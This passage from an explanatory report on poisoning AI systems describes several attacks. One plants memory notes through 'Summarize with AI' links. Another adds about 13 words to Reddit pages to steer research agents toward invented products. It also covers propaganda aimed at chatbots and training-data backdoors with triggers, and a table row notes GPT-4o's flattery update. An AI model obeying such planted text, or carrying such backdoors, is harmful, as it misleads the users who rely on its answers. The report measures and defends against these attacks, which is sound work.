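An accepted note does not control every later answer, but it gets another chance each time the software loads it. If every retrieval has a 25 per cent chance of changing the outcome, roughly the rate in most of the MemoryDojo systems, and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

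1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94 per cent

The true figure is probably lower, because a model that ignores a note once may well ignore it in similar conversations too.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were already trying to plant such notes. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies. The companies worked in fields including finance, health, legal services and food, and one sold security products.

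The method works because a link to most major assistants can also fill in the user's first message. A company puts such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a visitor clicks it, the assistant opens and receives a request to summarise the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets the summary and may never notice the instruction. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to remember. Free software and website plugins add the buttons automatically, so a company doesn't need to know how an assistant's memory works.

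Microsoft demonstrated the method on an assistant using an invented website. At the time, a single click was enough to add the site to the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source.

The 50 prompts from real companies are evidence of attempts, but Microsoft does not report how many succeeded. It says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks before. The count is also a poor measure of how common the practice is, because the researchers looked at links in email, while many of the buttons are on websites, and the count does not show how many people each prompt reached.

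None of this input looks hostile, since it all came from real businesses and a user might sincerely ask an assistant to remember a useful website. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may trust strangers' comments there too. A saved note could therefore make the assistant easier to influence through the pages it reads.

### From a question to a few pages

An assistant with web search turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the assistant reads a few of the top results, or sometimes only the short extract shown with each link. The assistant then writes its answer using what it has read.

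Planted text can affect an assistant's answer only if the assistant reads it. Suppose a search engine finds 5,000 pages on a subject and the assistant reads the top ten. An attacker who owns 4,000 of the pages (80 per cent) changes nothing if they all rank below tenth, whereas an attacker with one page (0.02 per cent) in third place supplies a tenth of the pages the assistant reads.

Getting a new page near the top of search results is difficult, but an attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well if the site lets the public contribute.

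### Thirteen words on a popular page

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this shortcut on three open-source research agents, which are programs that run many searches about a question and write a report with sources. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as how to cancel a Comcast subscription or which antivirus program to buy.

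They first ran the questions without interference and recorded which pages the search engine returned. Between 17 and 23 per cent of these pages came from sites where users write or post the content, mostly Reddit. The same pages kept coming up even when the wording of the question changed. One YouTube video appeared in an agent's results for 11 different questions about household products.

For each agent and topic, the team chose the user-written page that had come up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever that page appeared, added about 13 words recommending something invented, such as a restaurant that does not exist. The real page stayed unchanged, and if the search engine did not return it, the agent received unaltered results.

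The chance that a report names the invented product is the chance that the page comes up multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses the name:

| Agent | Altered page came up | Report named the product, if the page came up | Report named the product, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

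The abstract gives a success rate of 38 to 51 per cent of reports, but only for questions where the altered page came up. Across all questions, the rate was 22 to 37 per cent, which is still high given that the added words made up only 0.1 to 3.1 per cent of the text the agents retrieved.

Extra poison helped mainly by making the agent more likely to read some of it. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. Altering every page from one Reddit forum raised the rate to 51 per cent for STORM. For OmniThink, the rate was 20 per cent, slightly lower than with a single altered page, although the altered text reached that agent far more often.

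Planted text longer than about one sentence was no more effective. On the Comcast questions, when Co-STORM retrieved the page, eight words put the invented name into 15 per cent of its reports, 13 words into 72 per cent, and about 21 words into 100 per cent, so the original 131-word passage could do no better. In STORM's reports, the name appeared somewhat less often with 131 words than with 21. These percentages come from one topic and few questions, so small differences mean little.

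In those tests the agents saw only search extracts of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks the simple method they use to open pages. The team also gave them whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with 130 planted words at the end. When an altered thread came up, the agents named the product in 30 to 53 per cent of reports, despite the genuine discussion that came before the planted words.

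The subject mattered more. When the altered page came up, agents recommended an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats unknown cryptocurrencies more cautiously. For weight-loss supplements, the chosen page never came up, probably because health authorities' websites dominated the results.

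In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that many of these systems treat text resembling the user's question as more likely to be accurate. An attacker can therefore phrase a comment as an answer to a question people often ask. Zhang added that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same.

The experiment gave the attacker some advantages. The team chose topics where forum posts are a popular source of advice, and picked the target pages after seeing which ones came up for the same questions used in the experiment. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, wrote the reports. The attack counted as a success if a report mentioned the invented product anywhere, even after several real ones. But the team always put the planted text at the end, where an agent is least likely to read it.

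A later test used a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from real forum posts. The altered page came up for only 21.5 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of all the reports named a compound that does not exist. The wider range of questions made the page come up less often, but when it did, the agent still named the compound 46.5 per cent of the time, much as before.

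Nobody has shown the same success rates on a commercial product. Testing one would have required the team to post false advice on the live web, so they only checked which sources two commercial systems cited. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but just three of the 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. OpenAI's system may be much harder to influence this way, or it may read such pages without citing them.

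A real comment would also have to get past moderators. Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and fake accounts. But the volunteers who run its forum on "biohacking" banned discussion of peptides because promotional posts had overwhelmed them. Like the "Summarize with AI" buttons, this shows that companies are trying to influence assistants, but not how often they succeed.

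### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through the web used millions of articles. They came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, unrelated to the Russian newspaper, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

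Researchers at the American Sunlight Project use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the internet with propaganda to influence AI chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they call this the "potential intent" of a Russian network, which they infer because it publishes a huge amount but has very few readers.

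In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. They asked each chatbot about 15 of the claims in three ways (full text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, 2025). One question was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 48 per cent debunked the claim and 18 per cent avoided the question.

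The audit gives stronger evidence that chatbots repeated these claims than that the network caused them to. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 of all the answers linked to a Pravda article that made one, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, so some of those answers may have relied on the network without showing it. Others may have used the outlets that the network copies from.

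Together, the answers linked to 92 different Pravda articles. Testing more claims would presumably have turned up others, but the audit gives little support to NewsGuard's statement that 3.6 million articles are "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

A link in an answer shows that the chatbot fetched the page, but an answer without one could also reflect what the model learned in training. Some developers exclude the network's sites from their training data for this reason, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

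### Questions that nobody else has answered

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit from April 2025, found a much lower rate. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Most of those citations came in answers that disputed the claim or called it unverified, and only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

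How often the answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the question. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of their 160 answers cited Pravda. Another five matched obscure details in Pravda articles, such as claims about particular laboratories, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The remaining three were about claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and none of their 96 answers cited Pravda.

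According to the audit, chatbots fall back on such sites when they meet a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. It argues that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda in answers to all kinds of questions. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and not separating claims that a chatbot endorsed from claims that it flagged as disinformation. Sadeghi told DW that chatbots had given false answers even to neutral questions.

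Data voids and deliberate planting are compatible explanations. Someone plants a page, and the assistant reads it because few other pages cover the subject. An attacker who understood search engines would choose obscure subjects on purpose. The audit is good evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots say about well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that nobody was trying to manipulate them. With only 13 questions, it could easily have missed some successful attempts.

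Later studies also suggest that models are most vulnerable on obscure subjects. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, but Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 per cent of those cases, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent. Repeating a question could also change the answer. When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence and sometimes stated it as a fact.

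The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian outlet that is under European sanctions. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, 16.6 per cent of answers from five models used the outlet's material in ways that could spread its propaganda, and 52 per cent rejected or refuted the claims. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that was never available in ChatGPT.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated or supported the claim |
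|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | A mix of well-known and obscure Pravda claims | 5% |
| Demos, reported by Lasi.lv | 50 stories from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 Pravda claims, each asked in three ways | 33% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71%, including answers with warnings |

The table shows that no single percentage describes how far Russian propaganda has got into chatbots, because an auditor can get a high or low figure by choosing the questions. The audits also used different models and definitions, so the table does not show a trend over time.

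Chatbots cited the network even less often when answering questions from the German broadcaster NDR. The network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, but Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports that chatbots named the network as a source for only two of NDR's 30 questions.

Publishing in bulk still makes some sense for a publisher that wants to be the only source on many obscure subjects. One or two articles may be enough to influence any one answer, but the publisher can't know which questions people will ask. Repetition may also help a story rank higher or look better supported. Lawfare describes how a narrative that has saturated fringe outlets can end up in AI summaries. But none of these studies varied the number of articles about a claim while keeping everything else the same, so the size of the Pravda network doesn't show how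 much text an attacker needs.

GDI came closest to testing whether such sites cause the false answers. It blocked 191 of the sites from Claude's search results. Before the block, the sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers, and after it, they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Claude may have found the same claims elsewhere or followed the wording of the question, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect from the sites.

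### How far the change spreads and how long it lasts

Unlike poisoned weights, a planted web page reaches only people whose questions bring it up, but it can affect several products at once. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 37 user-written pages came up repeatedly in both STORM and Co-STORM, which use the same search engine, so one edit to such a page could influence both.

Web traffic roughly shows how many people propaganda sites reach through chatbots. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites in the last three months of 2025. Claude supplied nearly a tenth of the referrals to one site, News Pravda. Most of the visits went to larger outlets, where they made up a tiny part of the traffic. The count excludes people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking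 a link.

The notes an assistant saves are stored in the user's account, so replacing the model with a clean version would remove poison from the weights but leave a poisoned note in place. Users can delete the note in a few seconds if they find it, but Microsoft warns that many would not know that anything was wrong or where to look.

A planted page normally stops having an effect after someone removes the text and the search engine updates its copy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive, but they expect that attackers might have to keep reposting them in well-moderated forums. False text can last much longer on quieter pages. The researchers cite a contributor to Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fabricated articles about Russian history that went undetected for more than a decade.

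## How the amount of poison is measured and compared

In separate experiments, researchers have changed an AI system's output with 13 words on a Reddit page, 101 emails or 250 web documents. These figures are hard to compare because the experiments used different clean data, aims and definitions of success. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers and found few standard measures across tasks. Researchers also used terms differently. Some called an attack "stealthy" because its text was hard to detect, and others because it altered only a small fraction of the data.

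### What a sound measurement needs

A model may already do what the attacker wants some of the time, so researchers need a baseline from a model that received no poison. *PoisonBench* (2024), a set of tests for preference tuning, builds this into its definitions:

attack success = *f*(trigger) − *f*(clean)

stealth = 1 − |*f*(no trigger) − *f*(clean)|

*f* is how often the answers mention a name the attacker chose. The first two values come from the poisoned model, with and without the trigger, and *f*(clean) comes from a model trained the same way on clean data.

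The clean model needs the same ordinary training as the poisoned one because that training can change the baseline too. In the false financial news experiment, Hilel and colleagues found that unpoisoned models chose the false news in 26.75 per cent of tests after 2,000 ordinary ratings and 32 per cent after 10,000. Subtracting these rates from the poisoned results gives effects of 58 and 41 percentage points. Subtracting the highest unpoisoned rate in the experiment, 34 per cent, would instead give 51 and 39 points, which understates how much the extra clean data reduced the effect.

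Training also involves chance, so one poisoned model is weak evidence. If an attack succeeds in a fraction *p* of *N* independent runs, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

If an attack works half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 points with a hundred. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) averaged 100 runs when retesting attacks on image classifiers. One of the original papers had reported only ten runs with randomly chosen targets.

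Measuring how much results vary between training runs requires training more models, not just asking one model more questions. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 that were poisoned to teach them to work a chosen year, animal, place or name into poems and stories. Each trained model generated answers three times, so the error estimates cover random variation in the answers but not in the training. Hilel and colleagues trained 60 models for each of four false headlines at every dose, which covers both.

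Researchers also need to check that the model otherwise behaves normally. In PoisonForge, scores on three general tests changed by an average of one percentage point, and the planted content appeared in 0.47 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases similar to the trigger, to check that only the trigger itself set off the backdoor.

The choice of general tests affects whether poisoning is noticed. For *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 models with backdoors to test whether defenders could recover the triggers. The models' ordinary performance mostly held up, but some models' results on truthfulness tests changed a lot. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a model's helpfulness score rose by 18.3 points after training on data that included poisoned preference pairs, so an operator who looked only for a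 decline would have approved the model.

Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the attack success rate after a later change to the model, such as further training or a defence. Whether an attack must be sustained depends on how well it persists through more training on clean data. Measuring this once is not enough, because effects can fade at different speeds. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, one version of the German backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The amount of clean training is better counted in items or updates than in days, since one service may retrain every few hours and another once a year.

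### Telling count from share

To find out whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, researchers have to vary the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. The table gives invented results for two attacks, with the clean model's rate already subtracted.

| Clean items | Attack A: 10 poisoned items | Attack A: 100 | Attack A: 1,000 | Attack B: 10 poisoned items | Attack B: 100 | Attack B: 1,000 |
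|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 46% | 93% | 4% | 45% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 44% | 92% | 0% | 5% | 46% |
| 1 million | 2% | 43% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

In attack A, 100 poisoned items work almost equally well in all three rows, so success depends on the number of poisoned items. In attack B, 100 poisoned items among 10,000 work as well as 1,000 among 100,000, so success depends on the poisoned share of the total.

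The top row alone could not separate the two attacks, because the number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset rise together when the clean data stay fixed. ToxScreen has the same limitation as a guide to how much poison an attack needs. Hughes and colleagues keep all the clean examples and add enough poisoned ones to reach a share of 1, 5 or 10 per cent. This is sensible for testing detectors, but it cannot show whether poisoning a larger dataset would take more examples.

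Many attacks will fall somewhere between A and B. Suppose that the count needed for a given success rate, *k*, grows in proportion to *N*ᶜ, where *N* is now the number of clean items. Measurements at two dataset sizes then give

*c* = log(*k*₂/*k*₁) / log(*N*₂/*N*₁)

The exponent *c* describes how the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data. It is 0 if success depends on the number of poisoned inputs and 1 if it depends on their share of the data. If a hundred times as much clean data requires ten times as much poison, *c* is 0.5. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their GPT-3.5-turbo results implies a *c* of about 0.03 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. For the detector that stores every point, *c* is 1, and for the one with a fixed step, it is 0.

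The content of the extra clean data also matters. In the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, the training data always contained one refusal of a harmful request for each poisoned example. For a given amount of poison, larger datasets therefore added harmless conversations but no refusals. The result is good evidence that unrelated data do not dilute this backdoor, but it provides little evidence about the effect of data that compete with it directly.

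The count and the share of poisoned data both depend on the unit used. In PoisonForge, poisoned examples made up 1 per cent of the examples but about 1.8 per cent of the tokens, because they were longer than average. The data contained 10 poisoned examples, but the models went through it six times, so they processed poisoned examples 60 times. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1 per cent while changing the size of an image dataset, and found no consistent trend across attacks. They concluded that the percentage alone is not a fair way to compare attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

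### Results that can mislead

Multiple-choice tests can make a small change look large. Hilel and colleagues counted the poisoning as successful whenever the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Suppose the true answer has a probability of two in a million, and poisoning raises the false answer from one in a million to three in a million. The score for that question goes from 0 to 100 per cent, although the model would almost never write either answer. Such a test can detect an early shift in preference, but it does not measure how often users will see the false answer.

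*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also tested the answers that models wrote themselves. With 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on 30 per cent of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7 per cent for a Qwen model. According to the paper, the learned preference carried over only partly to written answers. One explanation it offers is that DPO trains a model to rank the poisoned answer above the alternative, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write it.

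Small models take little compute to train repeatedly, but it isn't clear whether their results overstate or understate the danger to large models. Hilel and colleagues attribute the high rate they measured without poisoning to the weakness of their 7-billion-parameter model, which produces made-up output even without an attack. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability in models from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Fendley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models seemed easier to poison.

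Unrealistic training data and methods have made some attacks look more effective than they are. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that researchers had tested several image attacks by fine-tuning a classifier on the same images it was first trained on. When the fine-tuning images were different, three of the four attacks they examined did worse. The success rates of two attacks fell from 92 and 88 per cent to 51 and 19 per cent when the classifiers were trained by more usual methods, including randomly flipping and cropping the images.

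Reporting only the best of many attempts is another way to exaggerate. In PoisonForge, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent success in their most vulnerable configuration, and the highest figure was 91.5 per cent. The average over all models and configurations was 38.8 per cent. Similarly, if a backdoor works on 1 per cent of tries, the chance that it works at least once in 32 tries is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28 per cent

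Both kinds of figure can be useful, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, and one who can predict the best configuration will use it. But neither the 91.5 per cent nor the 28 per cent figure describes a typical attempt.

### What current benchmarks require

ToxScreen has some of the strictest controls. For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues train a matching clean model and measure attack success with and without the trigger. For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, they also test on three sets of requests not used in training, which helps distinguish a general change in behaviour from memorisation of the training examples. They check the model's other abilities with four standard tests.

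PoisonForge requires separate sets of target and unrelated tasks, with 500 test items for each target task and 500 in total across the unrelated ones. Sun and colleagues found no mentions of the planted content on unrelated tasks before fine-tuning. A baseline matters just as much on the target tasks, because a clean model asked for a poem may mention an animal or a year without any poisoning.

For image classifiers, Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the number of poisoned images, limit how much the attacker can alter each one, and choose the targets at random. One of their tests allows 25 poisoned images among 2,500. They try each attack on a model the attacker has studied and on others the attacker has not seen.

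None of these three benchmarks uses persistence as a main measure. They are better suited to comparing attacks at a given dose than to measuring how the necessary dose changes as a service grows.

Broader security guidance is less specific about experiments. Vassilev and colleagues' guide for NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which at least gives researchers a common way to describe what they tested. *AI security testing*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists poisoning of the data, the model or the training supply chain among the threats to test for.

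### The cases side by side

"Unknown" in this table means no published figure gives a definite answer. Laboratory counts include only the poison that reached the system, and an attacker may have to send much more.

| Case | What is updated | Clean data | Poisoned count | Poisoned share | Effect | Persistence | Where seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown, possibly nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Offensive public posts | Unknown | Field |
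| Detector that stores every point | Average of all points | 10,000 points | 17,183 | 63% | Malicious request gets through | Shift halves after 27,183 clean points | Calculation |
| Detector with a fixed step of 0.001 | Running average | Any amount before the attack, none during it | 1,000 | 100% during the attack | Malicious request gets through | Shift halves after about 693 clean points | Calculation |
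| Image classifier, Pang and colleagues | Weights, batch by batch | About 2 million image views | About 100,000 image views | 4.76% | Accuracy falls from 82% to 28% in the next update | Unknown | Laboratory |
| SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues | Word scores | 10,000 emails | 101 | 1% of emails, about 75% of words | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified | Unknown | Laboratory |
| Gmail campaigns, 2017–18 | Spam filter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Field |
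| VirusTotal, 2020 | File collection; effect on models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Broken files classified as ransomware | Unknown | Field |
| Invented animal, Hilel and colleagues | Weights | 1,800 ratings | 200 | 10% | False claim chosen in 51–65% of tests, against 5% before | Unknown | Laboratory |
| False financial news, Hilel and colleagues | Weights | 2,000 or 10,000 ratings | 1,000 | 33% or 9% | Rise of 58 or 41 points in multiple-choice tests | Unknown | Laboratory |
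| Poisoned prompts, Chen and colleagues | Weights | 3,960 prompts | 40 | 1% | Toxicity with the trigger of 0.25, against 0.07 for the untouched model | Unknown | Laboratory |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Unknown | None, as there was no attacker | None | Flattery | Days, until OpenAI withdrew the update | Field |
| Gibberish backdoor, Souly and colleagues | Weights | 12–260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.0035–0.00016% | Gibberish after the trigger | Unknown after assistant training | Laboratory |
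| GPT-3.5-turbo switching to German, Souly and colleagues | Weights | About 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | Over 80% success | Below 30% after about 100 opposing examples | Laboratory |
| Agent backdoor with file path, Hu and colleagues | Weights | About 100 billion tokens | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | Command produced at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests | Survived three later stages of training | Laboratory |
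| Same backdoor, smaller dose | Weights | About 100 billion tokens | 250 documents | 0.00005% | None | Not applicable | Laboratory |
| "Summarize with AI" link, Microsoft | Saved notes | Not applicable | One click | Not applicable | Site saved as a trusted source | Until someone deletes the note | Demonstration |
| Research agents, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Nothing | Other text the agent retrieved | About 13 words on one page | 0.1–3.1% of retrieved text | Invented product named in 22–37% of reports | While the text stays available | Laboratory |
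| Pravda network | Unknown | Unknown | 3.6 million articles in 2024 | Unknown | Chatbots repeated its claims, cause unproven | Unknown | Field |

No real-world case has both a known amount of poison and an effect traced to it. Numerical estimates can therefore come only from laboratory results, most of which don't show how long the effect lasts.

### What changes the amount needed

The update rule can matter more than the amount of clean data. The detector that stores every point needs 17 times as many poisoned points as the one with a fixed step. For language models, Sun and colleagues found that calculating the loss on the whole text instead of only the answer substantially reduced the attack's success. With the same poisoned examples, more of the training signal came from text that the attacker had no reason to change.

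Clean data counteract poison most when they include examples that conflict with it, and few clean examples conflict with an invented trigger. In retrieval, planted text competes only with the other text the system fetches. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research on achieving a high attack success rate by adding very few items to a retrieval database.

An attack is easier if its trigger is rare but harder if the model must learn a precise output, which may be part of the reason that 250 documents planted gibberish but not an exact command. Sun and colleagues found that mentioning the planted content five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled success. Success fell from 34 per cent for texts of 100 words to 12 per cent for texts of 1,000.

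An attacker who doesn't know the system may need more poison than one who does, or may fail with the same amount. In one test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the best image attack worked 85 per cent of the time on the model the attacker had studied and 8.5 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. But Goldblum and colleagues describe two other attacks that succeeded against Google's AutoML, a commercial service for training image classifiers. Attacks on language models often require less knowledge of the system, because attackers can simply write the words they want the model to learn.

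Filtering keeps some poison out of the training data, so even an attack that needs very little poison there can require an attacker to send far more. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments for 250 to reach the training data.

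## Defences and what they have been shown to do

A service can make poisoning harder by accepting only a few items from each account, even before it checks their content. An attacker then needs more accounts, which are usually harder to get than more clicks.

Suppose a company collects 50,000 ratings of its chatbot in a week from 20,000 honest users. Of these users, 19,000 send one rating each and 1,000 enthusiasts send 31 each. The table shows how many accounts an attacker would need to supply one poisoned rating for every ten honest ones, and how many to supply 200 poisoned ratings in total.

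| Ratings accepted per account | Honest ratings kept | Accounts needed for one poisoned rating per ten honest | Accounts needed for 200 poisoned ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 39,000 | 195 | 10 |
| 5 | 24,000 | 480 | 40 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

A limit of five ratings per account stops an attack by a single scripted account, but it also discards 52 per cent of the honest ratings, all from the most active users. If the attack needs a share of the data, it now takes 480 accounts, and more as the service grows. If it needs a fixed number of ratings, which Hillel and colleagues think is closer to the truth, 40 accounts are enough however many honest users there are, and one patient person could open that many.

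Checks for fake accounts make the attack harder still. If a check catches 90 per cent of them, the attacker has to open about 400 to keep 40. But if the check also flags 1 per cent of the 20,000 honest users, that is 200 people. With only 40 fake accounts on the service, the 36 it catches would make up 15 per cent of the accounts flagged, so the company could not safely ban them all without further review. The webmail study from 2011 reported a much lower false positive rate, 0.17 per cent, but it used four months of votes, which is far more evidence than a detector has for an account that has sent five ratings.

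### Records of where data came from

A source record lists which account or website supplied each item, and when. It lets an operator compare items from the same source and find them later, but it blocks nothing by itself. In the VirusTotal case, the shared compile time showed that the broken ransomware samples were variations on a single file.

Records can also protect datasets that are only lists of web addresses. The list's maker can store a fingerprint of each page, a short code computed from the page's contents. Anyone who downloads the page later computes the code again and discards the page if the codes differ. This would catch changes made by an attacker who buys an expired domain, but it would also discard every page its owner innocently updated. It gives no protection if the page was already poisoned when the list's maker took the fingerprint.

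### Testing each email before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues, who made the SpamBayes filter unusable with 101 emails, also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. To check a new email, it trains a small filter on 20 emails, once with the new email and once without, and counts the mistakes each version makes on 50 others. It does this with five random samples and discards the new email if including it causes too many extra mistakes.

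The test used 120 ordinary spam emails and 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the general attack. The defence caught every attack email and discarded none of the ordinary spam. On average, an attack email reduced the number of legitimate emails the small filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while an ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4.

The gap was probably so clear because the attack emails were very long. A spammer who spread the same words over many shorter emails might keep each one under the threshold. The test missed the targeted attack because that attack makes the filter misjudge one future email, which isn't among the 50 the defender uses for checking.

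The method also needs at least five training runs for each new email, or 50,000 for a collection of 10,000. This takes little computation when training means counting words in 20 emails, but it is infeasible for a large language model.

Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the cut-off scores at which the filter calls an email spam or legitimate, so that if an attack raises every email's score, the cut-offs rise too. With this defence, no legitimate mail went to the spam folder. But even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the mail, the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", so users would still have had to sort through it.

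### Telling helpful users from trolls

Meta had to deal with hostile users of its public chatbot, BlenderBot 3. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a test of how well a model can learn from a mixture of honest and dishonest users. The model has to learn to recognise safe messages from 200 examples labelled by users, about ten per user. The researchers took real messages with known labels and changed some of the labels to simulate dishonest users.

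The filters split the messages into several parts, train a model on all but one part, and compare its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. One filter removes each label that differs from the model's prediction. Another removes everything from a user whose labels differ too often. A third removes the users whose labels differ most often, then the remaining suspect labels.

The table gives the final model's error rates. In the last two columns, half the users are trolls.

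| Filter | All users honest | Trolls flip 80% of their labels | Trolls send subtle abuse and mark it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspect users, then labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of evidence cut the error from 31 to 12 per cent, which is most of the possible improvement. Removing users alone worked less well because it also discarded the correct labels that the trolls supplied.

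A checking model that is often wrong about single labels can still identify trolls from a user's history. If the model makes mistakes on 30 per cent of messages, it will disagree with 30 per cent of an honest user's labels and 62 per cent of the labels from a troll who flips 80 per cent. An operator that rejects anyone who disagrees with the model on at least half of ten labels would catch 87 per cent of such trolls and wrongly reject 15 per cent of honest users. With 40 labels from each user, the same rule would catch 96 per cent of trolls and wrongly reject 0.6 per cent of honest users. Limiting the labels accepted from each account weakens this check, because an operator that keeps only five labels per user has less evidence for judging anyone.

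The filters made matters worse against trolls who sent only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse, so the checking model would learn the trolls' labels and find nothing suspicious in them. An attacker who uses a rare word or an invented trigger has the same advantage.

They also tried the approach on real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Crowdworkers judged 31 per cent of people's messages to be poor quality, and 42 per cent of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 messages from 81 conversations, a method that considered each user's other messages identified bad messages better than one that judged each message alone. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered messages or study whether errors would build up over repeated updates.

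### Honest people who disagree

These filters detect disagreement, so they can reject honest users. Suppose most users consider a word an insult, but one community uses it as a greeting. If six of a member's ten labels involve that word, the member will disagree with the majority's model six times, and a filter that rejects users at five disagreements will discard all ten labels. The next version of the model then learns nothing about the community's usage, so the same people will disagree with it again.

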